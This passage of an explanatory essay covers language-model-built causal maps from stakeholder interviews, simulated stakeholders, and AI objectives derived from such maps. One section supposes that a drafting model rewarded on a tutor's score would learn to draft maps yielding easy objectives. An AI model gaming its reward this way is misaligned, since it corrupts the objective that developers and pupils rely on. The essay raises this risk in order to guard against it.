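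*Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026) describes a method in which a language model removes duplicate factors, sorts the rest into themes and merges those it classifies as facets of the same concept. Every original factor has a place in the final map, but merging loses some distinctions. For example, "cost of an appointment" and "distance to the clinic" could both become "access to care", even though they need different remedies.

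Powell's map also left out links that only one person had mentioned. If one person in a hundred would mention a link, it has about a 50% chance of being left out after 163 interviews. With 10,000 interviews, it would almost certainly stay in. Interviewing more people can therefore keep rare knowledge in the map, provided that the cut-off is a fixed number of people and not a share of them. A fixed cut-off also lets in more coding mistakes as the sample grows, so someone should read the quotations behind the rarest links.

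Koçak's team kept more of the disagreement by merging the optimists' and pessimists' arguments separately and counting the speakers behind each one. For example, 12 speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, and 10 argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The researchers then matched the two lists by hand. A developer could do the same for patients and doctors, or any other groups that expect different effects from an AI system.

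Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, used language models to extract fuzzy cognitive maps from text. When they ran these maps, the values settled into the same repeating cycles as in maps made by people, even though the maps had different numbers of factors and links. This is encouraging for forecasting, but it is not enough to show that software has preserved what people said, because maps that settle in the same way can still disagree about what happens when an AI system changes one factor.

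### Simulated stakeholders

A developer could go further and ask a language model to play the stakeholders. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* comes close to this. In its method, ChatGPT 5.2 infers who might view a problem differently and writes a separate objective for each of them. Researchers then choose which perspectives to keep. In one test, about a town that pollutes a nearby lake, the perspectives could include those of the government, individuals and factory owners.

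The team checked the results against its own description of a hypothetical town, so there were no real residents to check them. The test shows that ChatGPT can turn a description into a working simulation after some corrections, but not that it can identify what residents want. The team avoided the "Thinking" version of ChatGPT, partly because it kept adding components that the description didn't mention.

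Simulations are probably least reliable for the people that workshops already tend to miss. In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) point out that children, older adults, Indigenous societies and people in places with little internet access may be missing from the web data that models learn from. A model can still answer fluently on their behalf, and a developer might not notice that the answer is based on little data.

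Simulated people may be useful for rehearsal. In *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a user played a researcher who advised simulated institutions on land use. The user recommended technically sound policies, but competing lobbying kept the institutions from fully adopting them. A planner could learn from this to expect resistance, though one user's session isn't enough to predict what real institutions would do.

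*How to build a campfire?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reason for involving people in modelling. Participation may reduce distrust, improve the model, or be right in itself. A simulated farmer might improve a model by drawing attention to irrigation, but the simulation gives real farmers no reason to trust the resulting decision and no say in it.

### When an AI system helps write its own objective

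Suppose a company uses a language model to interview pupils and draft a map, then takes the objective for an AI tutor from that map. If the tutor runs on the same model, any gap in the model's knowledge will affect both the map and the tutor. The model might overlook that frequent hints make pupils dependent on help. The map would then have no arrow from hints to dependence, "exercises completed" would look like a good proxy, and the tutor would predict no harm from giving more hints. Teachers drawing their own map might have included that arrow.

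The pupils' answers may not be independent either. Schoenberg and colleagues warn of echo chambers in automated modelling, and a popular chatbot could create a large one:

chatbot's causal claims → (+) users' beliefs → (+) interview answers → (+) links in the map → (+) chatbot's causal claims.

Millions of users could agree about a cause because they all asked the same chatbot. A developer might mistake this agreement for strong evidence, when it is closer to one opinion counted millions of times. Asking people what they have seen for themselves would help separate their experience from what they have read.

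If a company rewarded the drafting model whenever the finished tutor scored well, the model would learn to draft maps that lead to easy objectives, even if nobody intended this. The company should therefore keep the tutor's scores out of the drafting model's training. It could also have another company's model draft a second map, although models trained on similar text may have the same gaps.

### Tracing arrows and returning the map

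Attaching a quotation to every arrow lets anyone check where it came from. A matching quotation proves that someone said those words, but the arrow may still misrepresent what they meant. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) notes that tools for turning text into diagrams don't necessarily resolve uncertainty about interpretation. Checking quotations also can't reveal claims that the model skipped, so checkers should also read some randomly chosen transcripts in full.

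A well-documented arrow may still be false. Causal Map treats each link as evidence that somebody claims a cause, without estimating how strong the effect is. The company would learn what pupils believe from two hundred quotations about hints and dependence, but it would need a trial to find out how much hints affect dependence.

The people interviewed can correct some misreadings. Powell's software ended its interviews with a summary and asked whether it was right. In 128 of the 163 interviews, the person asked for no changes, and in seven they asked for a correction or expressed dissatisfaction. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since online workers with a time limit have little reason to prolong an interview. They also approved only the written summary, because they never saw the arrows that GPT-4 later derived from their words.

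The company could instead show each pupil their own half-dozen arrows next to the quotations, with one deliberately false arrow among them. If most pupils accept the false one, their approval of the others means little. The company should tell pupils about the false arrow afterwards and remove it. When a pupil corrects an arrow, ordinary software can compare the old and new maps and list every change, so nobody has to rely on the language model to keep the rest unchanged.

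People should write down their own causal chains first, as Browne and Nabavi advise for workshops, and only then see a machine's draft. A small, varied group could draw the first map, and the language model could then suggest missing causes in a different colour. Each suggestion would stay out of the objective until the group had accepted it and someone had looked for evidence. Whoever writes the language model's instructions has much the same influence as a workshop facilitator, so the company should publish those instructions with the map.
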